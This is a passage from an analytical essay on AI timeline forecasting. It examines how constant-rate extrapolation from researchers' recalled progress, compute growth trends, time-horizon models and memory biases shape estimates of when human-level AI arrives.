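| 10% | Never | 180 | 99 | 65 | 30 |
| 20% | 264 | 80 | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 8 |

A ratio of 1.1 means that the second decade brought 10 percent more progress than the first, so the pace grew by just under 1 percent per year. Few people would notice such a change in their own field, so a ratio of 1.1 is compatible with Hanson's report of no "noticeable acceleration" in the areas he knew. If the growth continues, the wait falls from 380 years to 153. With a ratio of only 1.02, it would still fall to 279 years.

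Such small changes matter because the extrapolation is so long. Over a 380-year wait, a pace that grows by 10 percent each decade ends up about 37 times as fast as it began. A subfield that is already halfway has only twenty years to go at a constant pace, so the same growth shortens its wait by three years.

Acceleration also makes the recalled fraction less important. At a constant pace, the forecasts implied by answers of 5 percent and 10 percent are 200 years apart. If both researchers have seen the pace double from one decade to the next and it keeps doubling, the gap is 10 years. Most of the disagreement among Hanson's respondents would then shrink to a few decades, and the forecast would depend mainly on r, which he never asked them to estimate.

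For a given fraction and ratio, the years to go are proportional to the look-back period, as they are at a constant pace. For a respondent with six years' experience, which was typical in 2016, a recalled fraction of 13 percent implies 40 years to go at a constant pace, 24 at r = 1.1, and 8 at r = 2. However, a ratio of 2 is a much stronger claim over six years than over twenty, because the pace has to double every three years instead of every ten.

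### A pace that falls

If r is below 1, the subfield gains less in each period than in the one before. With a recalled fraction of 5 percent and a ratio of 0.9, it covered 2.6 points in the first decade and 2.4 in the second, and will cover 2.1 and 1.9 in the next two. These gains never stop, but they shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 26 percent. In general, progress levels off at

f/(1 − r²)

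and the subfield reaches human level only if this is greater than 1, which requires r to be greater than √(1 − f). For a recalled fraction of 5 percent, the threshold is about 0.975. If the second decade brought over 2.5 percent less progress than the first and the decline continues, the subfield never gets there. A larger fraction leaves more room, with thresholds of 0.95 for 10 percent and 0.89 for 20 percent.

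A slowdown therefore changes the forecast date more than an equal speedup. When f is 5 percent, a second decade that is 2 percent better than the first shortens the wait by about 100 years, while one that is 2 percent worse lengthens it by 377 years.

Two people on Hanson's list, Meese and Rossi, reported a slowdown, with recalled fractions of 5 and 10 percent. Any slowdown they could notice was probably larger than 2.5 or 5 percent, so if it continued at the same rate, neither area would ever reach human level. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a remark about the last twenty years, because a field can slow down after one major advance and speed up again after the next. Hanson's own areas might never reach human level if the slowdown he saw over thirty years continued, but they would take two to four centuries at the steady pace he saw over twenty.

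### What the half-career question leaves open

Knowing r exactly would still not determine the date. Suppose progress doubled from the first decade to the second and the subfield is now at 5 percent. The table gives five histories that fit these assumptions, each with a different future.

| The last twenty years | The years ahead | Years to go |
|---|---|---|
| The pace doubled for the second decade, in a temporary boom | It falls back to its earlier level | 570 |
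| The pace doubled once, ten years ago | It stays at the new level | 285 |
| The pace tripled once, five years ago | It stays at the new level | 190 |
| The pace rose by the same amount each year | It keeps rising by that amount | 85 |
| The pace rose by the same percentage each year | It keeps rising by that percentage | 39 |

If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the subfield now covers a third of a percentage point per year, and the remaining 95 points will take 285 years. If the pace has instead risen steadily, it started at 0.08 points per year, has reached 0.42, and rises by about 0.17 each decade. In both cases, a researcher would answer "the second half" to the half-career question.

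Constant-rate extrapolation gives 380 years, so Grace and colleagues are right that it overestimates the wait in four of the five cases. It underestimates the wait if the recent speed was temporary. In its analysis of the 2016 survey, AI Impacts notes that the date moves earlier if the acceleration continues, but that longer estimates may be more appropriate if the recent pace is not representative of the future.

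The surveys did not ask for the size of r either. Someone who ticks "about the same" may well have seen a difference of 10 percent in either direction. With a look-back of twenty years and a fraction of 5 percent, a steady acceleration of that size leads to human level in 153 years, while a steady deceleration of that size never reaches it.

A survey could do better by asking for two fractions, one for the whole period and one for its first half. These would give r, and fractions for a few more dates in between would help to distinguish a single jump from a steady rise. But at f = 5 percent, a subfield moving at a constant pace would have covered 2.5 percentage points in the first decade, and one with a ratio of 1.1 would have covered 2.4. No researcher can judge past progress that finely, yet this difference changes the forecast date by more than two centuries.

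Choosing among the possible futures therefore requires other evidence. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that the excitement of the time resembled earlier booms in the 1960s and the 1990s, when people had also pointed to demonstrations of new machine abilities. That resemblance makes a temporary boom more plausible. He also argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most of it consists of many small improvements and only a few large ones. One of his examples was the best available locomotive, whose performance had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He thought it most reasonable to assume that AI would progress as computer science and other technology had.

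The lack of large jumps is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI will appear all at once, but it is not evidence for a constant pace. A pace that grows by 1 percent a year has no jumps, yet it would shorten 380 years to about 150. To defend the longer figure, Hanson would need evidence that the pace does not grow. Whether it grows depends partly on the resources going into research.

### The Human Genome Project

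The Human Genome Project, the international effort begun in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA, sped up and then slowed down, and both changes would have misled anyone who assumed a constant pace. According to *Human Genome Research*, a US Department of Energy publication, the technology available in 1990 could have done the job, but would have taken an unacceptable amount of money and time. The project therefore spent much of its early effort on making mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times as efficient.

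By 1998 the sequencing centres had produced what Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, calls a "disappointing 10 percent" of the human genome sequence. They then scaled up their work, and in February 2001 they published a draft that covered more than 90 percent of the genome, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's press release *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Publishes Sequence and Analysis* (2001). The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* reports that the project ended in 2003, two years early, with about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes. Roughly 8 percent of the whole genome was still missing. UC Santa Cruz (2025), which co-led the later work, dates the first complete sequence to 2022.

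| Period | Share of the genome covered | Average pace per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1998 | 10 points | 1.3 points |
| 1998–2003 | 82 points | 16 points |
| 2003–2022 | 8 points | 0.4 points |

The paces are approximate because these sources do not all count coverage the same way, but they differ by far more than that could explain. In 1998, extrapolating at a constant rate from 10 percent in eight years would have given another 72 years, with the sequence complete in 2070. In 2003, extrapolating from 92 percent in thirteen years would have given a little over one more year. The remaining 8 percent took nineteen years because the missing stretches were highly repetitive and the methods that had worked well elsewhere could not handle them.

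Anyone who answered the half-career question in 2003 would have correctly said that progress had been much faster in the second half. A forecaster who took this as a sign of further acceleration would have expected the last 8 percent within months, which would have made the error worse.

The genome project's leaders had a great advantage over AI researchers because they knew roughly how long the sequence was and could count how much of it they had. They also had good reason to expect acceleration from the start. NHGRI describes how the project first greatly improved an existing method, Sanger sequencing, before using it for most of the work. AI researchers have to guess both how much work human-level AI will take in total and whether they are now mainly building tools or using them. The genome project is only one case, so it can't show how often research speeds up or slows down.

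### Experience and implied time in the 2016 survey

If AI progress has been accelerating, researchers who look back over a long period should report a slower average pace than those who look back over a short one. Their answers should then imply a longer time to human-level AI, even if everyone describes the same history correctly. The 2016 survey allows a rough test. In February 2020, Hanson suggested in an email that AI Impacts either limit the sample to people with at least twenty years in their field, as he had done, or see how the estimates varied with experience. AI Impacts grouped the 107 usable answers by years in the area and found large differences between the groups.

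| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years to go from 2020 | Median years to go from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 28 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 90 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 146 |

The eight people with at least twenty years' experience are also among the 38 with at least ten. Their median is about five times that of the newcomers, but well below the 372 years from Hanson's list, so experience seems to explain part of the difference between the two surveys. With only eight people, though, one or two different answers could change their median by decades.

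AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case the veterans' averages include many slow years that the newcomers never saw. Or people with less experience may overestimate how significant progress is.

The two explanations move the forecast in opposite directions. If the acceleration is real and continues, even the newcomers' 28 years is too long, since the pace in 2016 was already higher than their average. If the newcomers overestimate the progress they have seen, the veterans' 146 years is the better figure. Averaging the two groups' figures would give a forecast that is wrong under either explanation.

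### How much of the gap acceleration can explain

Suppose two researchers in the same subfield agree in 2016 on how much progress remains, but one has worked there since 1991 and the other since 2011. Each one's implied time is the remaining distance divided by the average pace that researcher has seen. The veteran has seen all the progress the newcomer has, plus any made in the previous twenty years. If there was none in those years, the veteran spreads the same progress over 25 years instead of 5, so the veteran's average pace is a fifth of the newcomer's and the implied time is five times as long.

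This is the largest effect acceleration can have. Any progress between 1991 and 2011 raises the veteran's average and brings the ratio below five. So if two people describe the same history accurately, the ratio of their implied times must be below the ratio of their look-back periods.

A steadily compounding pace always includes some progress in the earlier years, so it stays below this limit. If the look-back periods are T₁ for the veteran and T₂ for the newcomer, the ratio of their implied times is

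(T₁/T₂) · (1 − e^(−gT₂)) / (1 − e^(−gT₁))

The second part of this expression is less than 1 whenever g is positive, because T₂ is shorter than T₁. With look-back periods of 25 and 5 years, the ratio depends on how quickly the pace doubles.

| Time for the pace to double | Veteran's implied time divided by newcomer's |
|---|---|
| Never (constant pace) | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 2.6 |
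| 2 years | 4.1 |

The ratio in the survey was 146 to 28, or 5.2. AI Impacts does not report the typical look-back period in each group, so 25 and 5 years are guesses. If the veterans typically had 30 years and the newcomers 4, the limit on the ratio rises to 7.5. Acceleration alone could then produce the observed gap, but only if the pace doubled roughly every two years. A pace that doubled every ten years would give a ratio of only 2.1.

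If the pace had kept doubling every two years from 2016, the remaining distance implied by either group's answers would have taken only about five years to cover. Few respondents can have believed this, since the survey's median direct forecast for HLMI was 40 years away. Steady acceleration may well explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, the pace would have to have risen much faster than the respondents' own forecasts suggest.

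Something else must therefore have contributed. Newcomers may have overestimated progress, and the veterans may also have worked in different subfields. Someone with twenty years in an area by 2016 had entered it before deep learning became dominant, while many newcomers probably chose their area because it was doing well. If so, the two groups are describing different histories, and the limit on the ratio does not apply.

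People may also report much the same fraction of progress whatever period they are looking back over. An implied time of 146 years for a veteran with 25 years' experience corresponds to a recalled fraction of about 15 percent, and so does an implied time of 28 years for a newcomer with 5 years' experience. These figures are not the actual medians, which AI Impacts does not give for each group, but they suggest that the groups may have differed much more in experience than in how much progress they reported. If researchers tend to report about 15 percent after both 5 and 25 years, the implied time mostly measures how long they have worked in the field.

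The direct forecasts make it less likely that newcomers are generally more optimistic about AI than senior researchers. If they were, they should have given earlier dates for HLMI as well as higher estimates of past progress. But in the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between the expected date of HLMI and seniority, measured in years since the start of a person's PhD.

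Veterans who expected HLMI in about 40 years must have expected much faster progress than their own past average, unless they never compared that forecast with the progress they recalled. Acceleration could reconcile the two. Suppose someone with 25 years' experience recalled a fraction of 15 percent, and progress was 1.6 times as fast in the second half of their career as in the first. If progress kept accelerating at that rate, doubling its pace roughly every 18 years, it would reach human level in about 40 years. But that rate of acceleration would make veterans' implied times only 1.4 times as long as newcomers', whereas in the survey they were five times as long.

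## Growing computing power and the scale on which progress is counted

Computing power, one of the resources behind AI research, has grown enormously. In 2021 Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, used that growth to argue against Hanson's estimate that human-level AI would take several centuries. The argument came out of interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future of AI, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

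### A tenth of the way to $10 billion

Xu and Shulman imagine someone who invests $1 at 10 percent a year and wants to reach $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. When is this investor a tenth of the way there?

Measured in dollars, an account growing from $1 to $10 billion is a tenth of the way there when it holds $1 billion, after 217 years. Anyone who multiplied that time by ten would expect the growth to take 2,174 years, nine times the actual time. Measured in logarithms, the account is a tenth of the way there when it holds $10, because it has completed one of the ten tenfold increases it needs. That takes 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives about the right total.

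Constant-rate extrapolation works on the logarithmic scale only while the interest rate stays the same, because then every tenfold increase takes equally long. At 5 percent a year, each tenfold increase would take 47 years, compared with 24 years at 10 percent.

The surveys did not tell respondents which kind of scale to use, so nobody knows whether their percentages resemble the investor's dollars or the logarithms.

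### What 372 more years would require

Suppose constant-rate extrapolation is right, so that researchers count progress in logarithms, as the investor does. Computing power for AI research rose roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents recalled. For progress to continue at the same pace for the next 372 years, computing power presumably has to keep growing at the same pace too. Xu and Shulman calculate what that would mean for the largest training run, the computation that produces a single AI model.

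1. The world economy has grown by about 3.5 percent a year. If spending on the largest training run grows with it for 372 years, it rises by a factor of 10^5.

2. The price of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, the same money comes to buy 10^48 times as much.

3. Together, the two increases multiply the computation in the largest training run by 10^53.

4. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Xu and Shulman took as the state of the art, needed about 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. Multiplying by 10^53 gives 10^76 FLOP.

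They round down at every step and leave out the rising share of the economy that went into AI. Including that share would have made the result even larger. They also acknowledge that the extrapolation goes past physical limits.

For comparison, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP. Some of her critics wanted to add the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Their highest figure, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10^60 FLOP. With 10^76 FLOP, someone could repeat the computation Cotra estimated 10^35 times.

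Computation also has a physical limit, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough energy for roughly 10^55 erasures at room temperature, and an ordinary computer erases many bits in a single FLOP. Evolution produced human intelligence with far fewer resources, so Xu and Shulman reject the requirement of 10^76 FLOP and the 372-year estimate along with it.

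The argument weakens as the estimate gets shorter. The table repeats the calculation, without rounding, for two estimates from the 2016 survey: 142 years among respondents with at least twenty years in their area, and 36 years among all respondents.

| Years to go from 2020 | Growth in spending | Growth in computation per dollar | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | 10^5.6 | 10^48.3 | 10^76.9 |
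| 142 | 10^2.1 | 10^18.4 | 10^43.6 |
| 36 | 10^0.5 | 10^4.7 | 10^28.2 |

Xu and Shulman call the figure for 142 years "more arguable but still extremely high". It would mean that AI needs about as much computation as evolution did, even though engineers, unlike evolution, can design deliberately.

They did not do the calculation for 36 years, which gives 10^28.2 FLOP. That is only about thirty times more than the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But the growth rates in the table describe the decades before 2012, and many respondents in 2016 were looking back on a few years in which computation for the largest deep learning models rose about tenfold a year. Another 36 years at that rate would lead to 10^59 FLOP, though the money would run out long before then.

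### If computing power is not the bottleneck

Even with unlimited hardware, researchers might not know what program to run, so someone could accept all this arithmetic and still deny that it matters. Similarly, Hanson thought, in his interview with AI Impacts, that having as much hardware as an insect is evidently not enough, because people could not yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, even if they tried. He said AI researchers might answer that they can already reproduce an insect's core functions.

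Forecasts depend heavily on which resource the forecaster thinks is scarce. Grace and colleagues cite a review of forecasting models. In that review, Cotra's model, which estimates the necessary computing power from brains and evolution, had a median of 2052, while a model that counts the insights still missing had a median later than 3000.

If insight is the bottleneck, 10^76 FLOP is just the amount of computing power that would happen to be available by the time people had worked out what to do, rather than the amount required. The comparison with evolution partly answers this objection, since evolution found human intelligence by trial and error, without insight. With 10^35 times the computation, researchers could search in the same way.

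However, evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Observers exist only on planets where it succeeded, so its success here is little evidence of how often it fails elsewhere. Xu and Shulman doubt that this adds much to the estimated difficulty, given the timing of the main steps in evolution and the number of abilities that evolved separately in unrelated animals. Ege Erdil, one of Cotra's critics, allowed for up to a millionfold increase for this reason. That would raise the estimate of evolution's computation to 10^47 FLOP, above the requirement for 142 years but far below the one for 372.

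### Hanson's own units

Hanson may not regard a very large requirement as absurd. In the blog post defending his book, he converted three centuries of AI progress into twenty doublings of the world economy, of fifteen years each. If brain emulations arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain, and an economy of emulations that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. His calendar dates therefore hold only while the economy grows at its present rate. Xu and Shulman take this to suggest that he really is extrapolating from growth in resources. Xu sent him a draft but got no response.

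But twenty doublings make the economy only a million times larger, a far smaller requirement than 10^53 times more computation. In the same post, Hanson expected hardware progress to slow in the coming decades, relative to other technologies, and gave this as a reason why AI would take longer.

Hanson had earlier suggested that hardware also determines how fast algorithms improve. Hardware and algorithms have advanced at roughly similar rates, although large companies make the hardware and many small groups devise the algorithms. For example, solving one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster in fifteen years, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. Hanson preferred the explanation that people always have plenty of ideas for algorithms but need faster computers to try them out. If so, algorithms will improve more slowly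 once hardware does.

Hanson argues for a logarithmic scale in another blog post, *Lognormal Jobs*. He supposes that the computing power needed to replace people follows a lognormal distribution across jobs, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Computing power that grows exponentially would then move along this curve at a steady speed and displace people at a fairly steady rate, apart from bursts and lulls where jobs bunch together.

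The rate is steady only near the middle of a bell curve, and a subfield at 5 percent is still in the tail. If computers could do 1 percent of jobs twenty years ago and can do 6 percent now, moving along the curve at the same speed would bring them to half of all jobs in about 40 years. At a constant 5 percentage points every twenty years, it would take 176. Hanson's own model therefore predicts acceleration in the subfields of most of the people he interviewed.

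### What researchers said about hardware

Xu and Shulman suspect that researchers judging progress give most of the weight to the last few increases in resources. They note that human brains have less than ten times as much tissue as chimpanzee brains, and that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolutionary history had passed. Yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 90 percent of the way to human level.

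The large surveys provide some direct evidence, since they also included questions about how progress depends on resources. In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators told 64 respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years and asked how much less progress there would have been if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50 percent less. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a median of 60 percent.

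If progress were proportional to the logarithm of the computing power that a dollar buys, it would have been 46 percent lower, because a fivefold improvement is 54 percent of a twentyfold one on a logarithmic scale. If progress were proportional to the computing power itself, it would have been 79 percent lower, because computing power would have risen from 1 to 5, a gain of 4, instead of from 1 to 20, a gain of 19. The organisers' example of 75 percent compares 5 with 20, not the gains. The 2016 median is close to the logarithmic figure of 46 percent, and the 2022 median is about halfway between 46 and 79 percent.

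Even a small departure from a logarithmic relation between computing power and progress has a large effect over centuries. Let C be computing power relative to the start of the look-back period, and suppose progress is proportional to C^k − 1. The relation is nearly logarithmic when k is close to 0 and linear when k = 1. For the hardware question, the loss of progress is 1 − (5^k − 1)/(20^k − 1). If C grows a thousandfold every twenty years, the half-career ratio, r, is 1000^(k/2). The formula for a steadily rising pace then gives the wait for a subfield that has come 5 percent of the way in twenty years.

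| Progress lost with 5-fold instead of 20-fold cheaper hardware | k | Half-career ratio (r) | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0 | 1 | 380 |
| 50% (2016 median) | 0.10 | 1.4 | 68 |
| 60% (2022 median) | 0.37 | 3.6 | 23 |
| 79% | 1 | 32 | 9 |

Answering 50 instead of 46 shortens the forecast wait by more than three centuries, and nobody can estimate so precisely what would have happened with slower hardware. The answers also may not be independent judgments, because the organisers described a fivefold fall in cost as "around half as far on a log scale", which could easily have prompted people to write 50.

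The table also assumes that all progress comes from hardware, which the other answers make doubtful. In both years, the median respondent also expected 50 percent less progress if algorithms had improved half as much. If hardware and algorithms made separate contributions that add up, these answers would imply that each accounts for practically all progress. Both answers can be right if better algorithms depend on better hardware, as Hanson suggested. Alternatively, the respondents, who each saw three of the five questions about resources, may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

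With half as many researchers, the median loss of progress was only 30 percent in 2016 and 25 percent in 2022. This roughly agrees with Hanson's remark that progress, where people have measured it, is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. Halving the number would then reduce progress by 29 percent.

Xu and Shulman's argument is hard to reconcile with the answers of Hanson's first respondents, who had noticed no acceleration. With an r of 3.6, nearly four fifths of a subfield's progress over twenty years would have come in the second decade, and people with twenty years' experience could hardly have missed the acceleration. The argument fits better with the large surveys, in which most respondents said recent progress had been faster.

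### Counting in computing power instead of years

If progress depends on growth in computing power, an implied time in years stands for an amount of growth. For Hanson's list, that amount is a nearly 10^54-fold increase, which would take 372 years at the old rate of about 1.4-fold a year. The table shows how long the same growth would take at other rates. It includes the experienced respondents of 2016, whose look-back period also fell mostly in the decades of slower growth.

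| Growth in computing power per year | Hanson's list | 2016 respondents with 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 77 years | 29 years |
| 2.5-fold | 135 years | 52 years |
| 1.4-fold | 372 years | 142 years |
| 1.035-fold | About 3,600 years | About 1,400 years |

The first row corresponds to recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The last row is the growth that would remain if chips stopped getting cheaper and spending grew only as fast as the economy.

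The estimate is longer for people whose look-back period already included the surge. If their past progress came with tenfold growth in computing power a year, then fivefold growth is a slowdown, and the 36 years from the 2016 survey become 52. But most respondents were probably not training the largest models, so their own computing power may have grown at a rate much closer to the old one.

Fivefold growth cannot continue for long, because most of it comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. If costs kept rising at that rate from $1 billion for a training run, they would exceed the world's annual economic output in a little over nine years.

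Some measures of growth have already slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers have also been getting more computation by training for longer, which has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Beyond that, it makes more economic sense to start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold growth would fall to between three- and fourfold, unless developers added chips faster.

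Electricity and construction also constrain the growth of computing power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. Four more years at 2.5-fold a year would bring it to about 470 gigawatts. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so 470 could power more than three times as many homes as the country has.

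A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and this can hold back individual models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The article gives the construction time of data centres as one of two temporary reasons for the pause in scaling.

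Spending on computing has not levelled off yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold a year and in OpenAI's at threefold. Epoch AI thinks the main trends in training compute and costs can continue through 2030.

Even the most optimistic estimate, 2042, would move later if growth in computing power slowed after 2030. That estimate comes from respondents to the 2023 survey, who had mostly watched a period of very rapid growth. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, and afterwards chips improve by 49 percent a year while spending grows with the economy, growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress would slow to roughly a quarter of its former pace. The twelve years of work remaining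 in 2030 would then take about 45 years, which moves the estimate to 2075.

### A model of the slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a similar result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a measure of ability that involves no recalled fractions. The measure is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

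In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ governs how much additional experiments help, and β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The paper also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of total computing power. The time horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates, which is possible in this model only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of AC multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon.

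Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains levelled off slightly among the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

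They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Both results start from the seven-month doubling time, so a faster trend would bring the dates forward.

The model assumes that only computing power limits how fast algorithms improve, which is a stricter form of Hanson's suggestion about hardware and algorithms. It therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research on their own. If AI systems can find better algorithms without more hardware, progress could continue at full speed, or even accelerate, while the growth of computing power slows.

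The time horizon also shows how much the choice of scale matters to a recalled fraction. A working month is about 10,000 minutes, so a system with a horizon of one hour has come 0.6 percent of the way to a month if progress is counted in minutes, but 44 percent of the way on a logarithmic scale starting at one minute.

### Percentage scores for general intelligence

Some researchers now score AI systems' general intelligence as a percentage, a method that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares systems with a well-educated adult on ten broad cognitive abilities, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57 percent. At that pace, about 12 points a year, a system would reach 100 percent early in 2029.

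The tests define human level, but equal gains in score may not take equal time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If this ability counted for half of the total and the other nine shared the rest, GPT-4 would score 15 percent and GPT-5 about 32, and the same extrapolation would give ten years from August 2025 instead of three and a half. Extrapolated on its own at a constant pace, long-term memory would never reach human level, because its score stayed at zero.

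The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen more steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while training compute has grown exponentially. A logarithmic scale would behave this way, but no point on the index marks human level, so nobody can use it to calculate what fraction of the distance to that level remains.

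## How well researchers can recall and estimate the fraction

Constant-rate extrapolation is so sensitive to small fractions that slight errors in researchers' answers can shift the forecast by centuries. Over a look-back period of twenty years, answers of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 percent give forecasts of 780, 380, 247 and 180 more years, respectively.

### Round numbers and averages

Every figure on Hanson's list is 5, 10 or 20 percent, a range of 5 to 10 percent, or an upper limit of 1 or 0.5 percent. If people round to the nearest five percentage points, an answer of 5 percent could mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. The table shows how much this rounding matters for a look-back of twenty years.

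| Answer | Years to go | Years to go if the answer is up to 2.5 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 247–780 |
| 10% | 180 | 140–247 |
| 20% | 80 | 69–94 |
| 50% | 20 | 18–22 |

Rounding an answer to 5 percent could make the forecast 133 years too long or 400 years too short. Which error is more likely depends on whether people tend to round up or down, and we can't tell that from the answers.

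The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose a subfield has come 5 percent of the way in 20 years, so that 380 years remain at the same pace. Half of its researchers say 2.5 percent and the other half say 10. Their average answer is 6.25 percent, which implies 300 more years. Converting each answer to a time and then averaging the times gives 480 years, because low answers affect the average time much more than the average fraction.

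The median is safer than the mean. If as many researchers guess too low as too high, and all look back over the same period, the median answer is 5 percent, which gives 380 years whether one takes the median before or after converting fractions to times. In the large surveys, though, the look-back periods differed, so the order matters even for medians. Suppose three researchers report 20 percent in five years, 10 percent in ten years and 40 percent in twenty years. Their implied remaining times are 20, 90 and 30 years, with a median of 30. Using the median fraction (20 percent) and the median look-back period (ten years) instead gives 40 years.

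### Remembering the starting level

Putting the levels A (start), B (now) and C (human level) into the formula gives

years to go = T × (C − B)/(B − A)

When progress has been small, the forecast depends mostly on how well researchers remember their subfield's starting level. Suppose a subfield has gone from 10 to 20 in twenty years, on a scale where human level is 100. At that rate, it will take another 160 years to reach human level. A researcher who misremembers the starting level as 13 would forecast 229 years, and one who remembers it as 7 would forecast 123. Misjudging the human level by the same three points changes the forecast by only six years.

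The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people partly reconstruct what they used to be like from their beliefs about how much people change. Someone who has just finished a Spanish course and believes that courses work may remember her earlier Spanish as worse than it was. If she believes she has no gift for languages, she may remember it as about as good as it is now. Ross used this idea to interpret a wide range of studies, but they concerned people's memories of their own attributes, so it is only a reasonable guess that the idea also applies to researchers' memories of their field.

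If it does apply, researchers who think their area has advanced quickly will remember its starting level as lower than it was, which makes the fraction too high and the implied time too short. Those who think it has stagnated will make the opposite mistake. Most respondents in the large surveys thought their area had sped up, so overestimating the fraction may have been the more common error among them. This could also partly explain why newcomers overestimate progress, if they do.

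An experiment on the early spread of COVID-19 suggests the opposite. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the total number of cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. The actual total rose faster every day, but the average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent.

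A researcher who remembers an accelerating subfield in this way will set A too high and may set B too low. Both errors make the fraction too small and the forecast too long. If the researcher in the example above understated the ten-point gain by 45.7 percent and the remaining distance stayed the same, the forecast would rise from 160 years to about 295. A researcher with this kind of memory would also notice less acceleration than there was, and might answer "about the same" to the half-career question.

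This error arises only if progress really accelerated on the scale the researcher has in mind. Lammers and colleagues also studied the general public over a period of days, so the size of the effect may be very different for specialists remembering decades. In a second experiment, they told some participants beforehand that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Those participants' guesses about the past curved upward more. A few sentences in a survey could therefore change what people report about the past, but nobody knows whether AI researchers would respond the same way.

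### Underestimating exponential growth

Most experiments on exponential growth ask people to predict the future rather than recall the past. In the best known, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a quantity that grew about 2.7-fold each year and asked for its value in the tenth year. Ninety percent gave less than half the value that exponential growth would produce.

Wagenaar and Sagaria modelled the answers by assuming that people continue the series with too small a growth factor. If the true factor is e^b, people use about e^(βb), and β was typically below 0.2. With β = 0.2, someone shown growth of 2.7-fold a year would expect a little over 1.2-fold. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series did not help. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a researcher with twenty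 years' experience may extrapolate no better than one with five.

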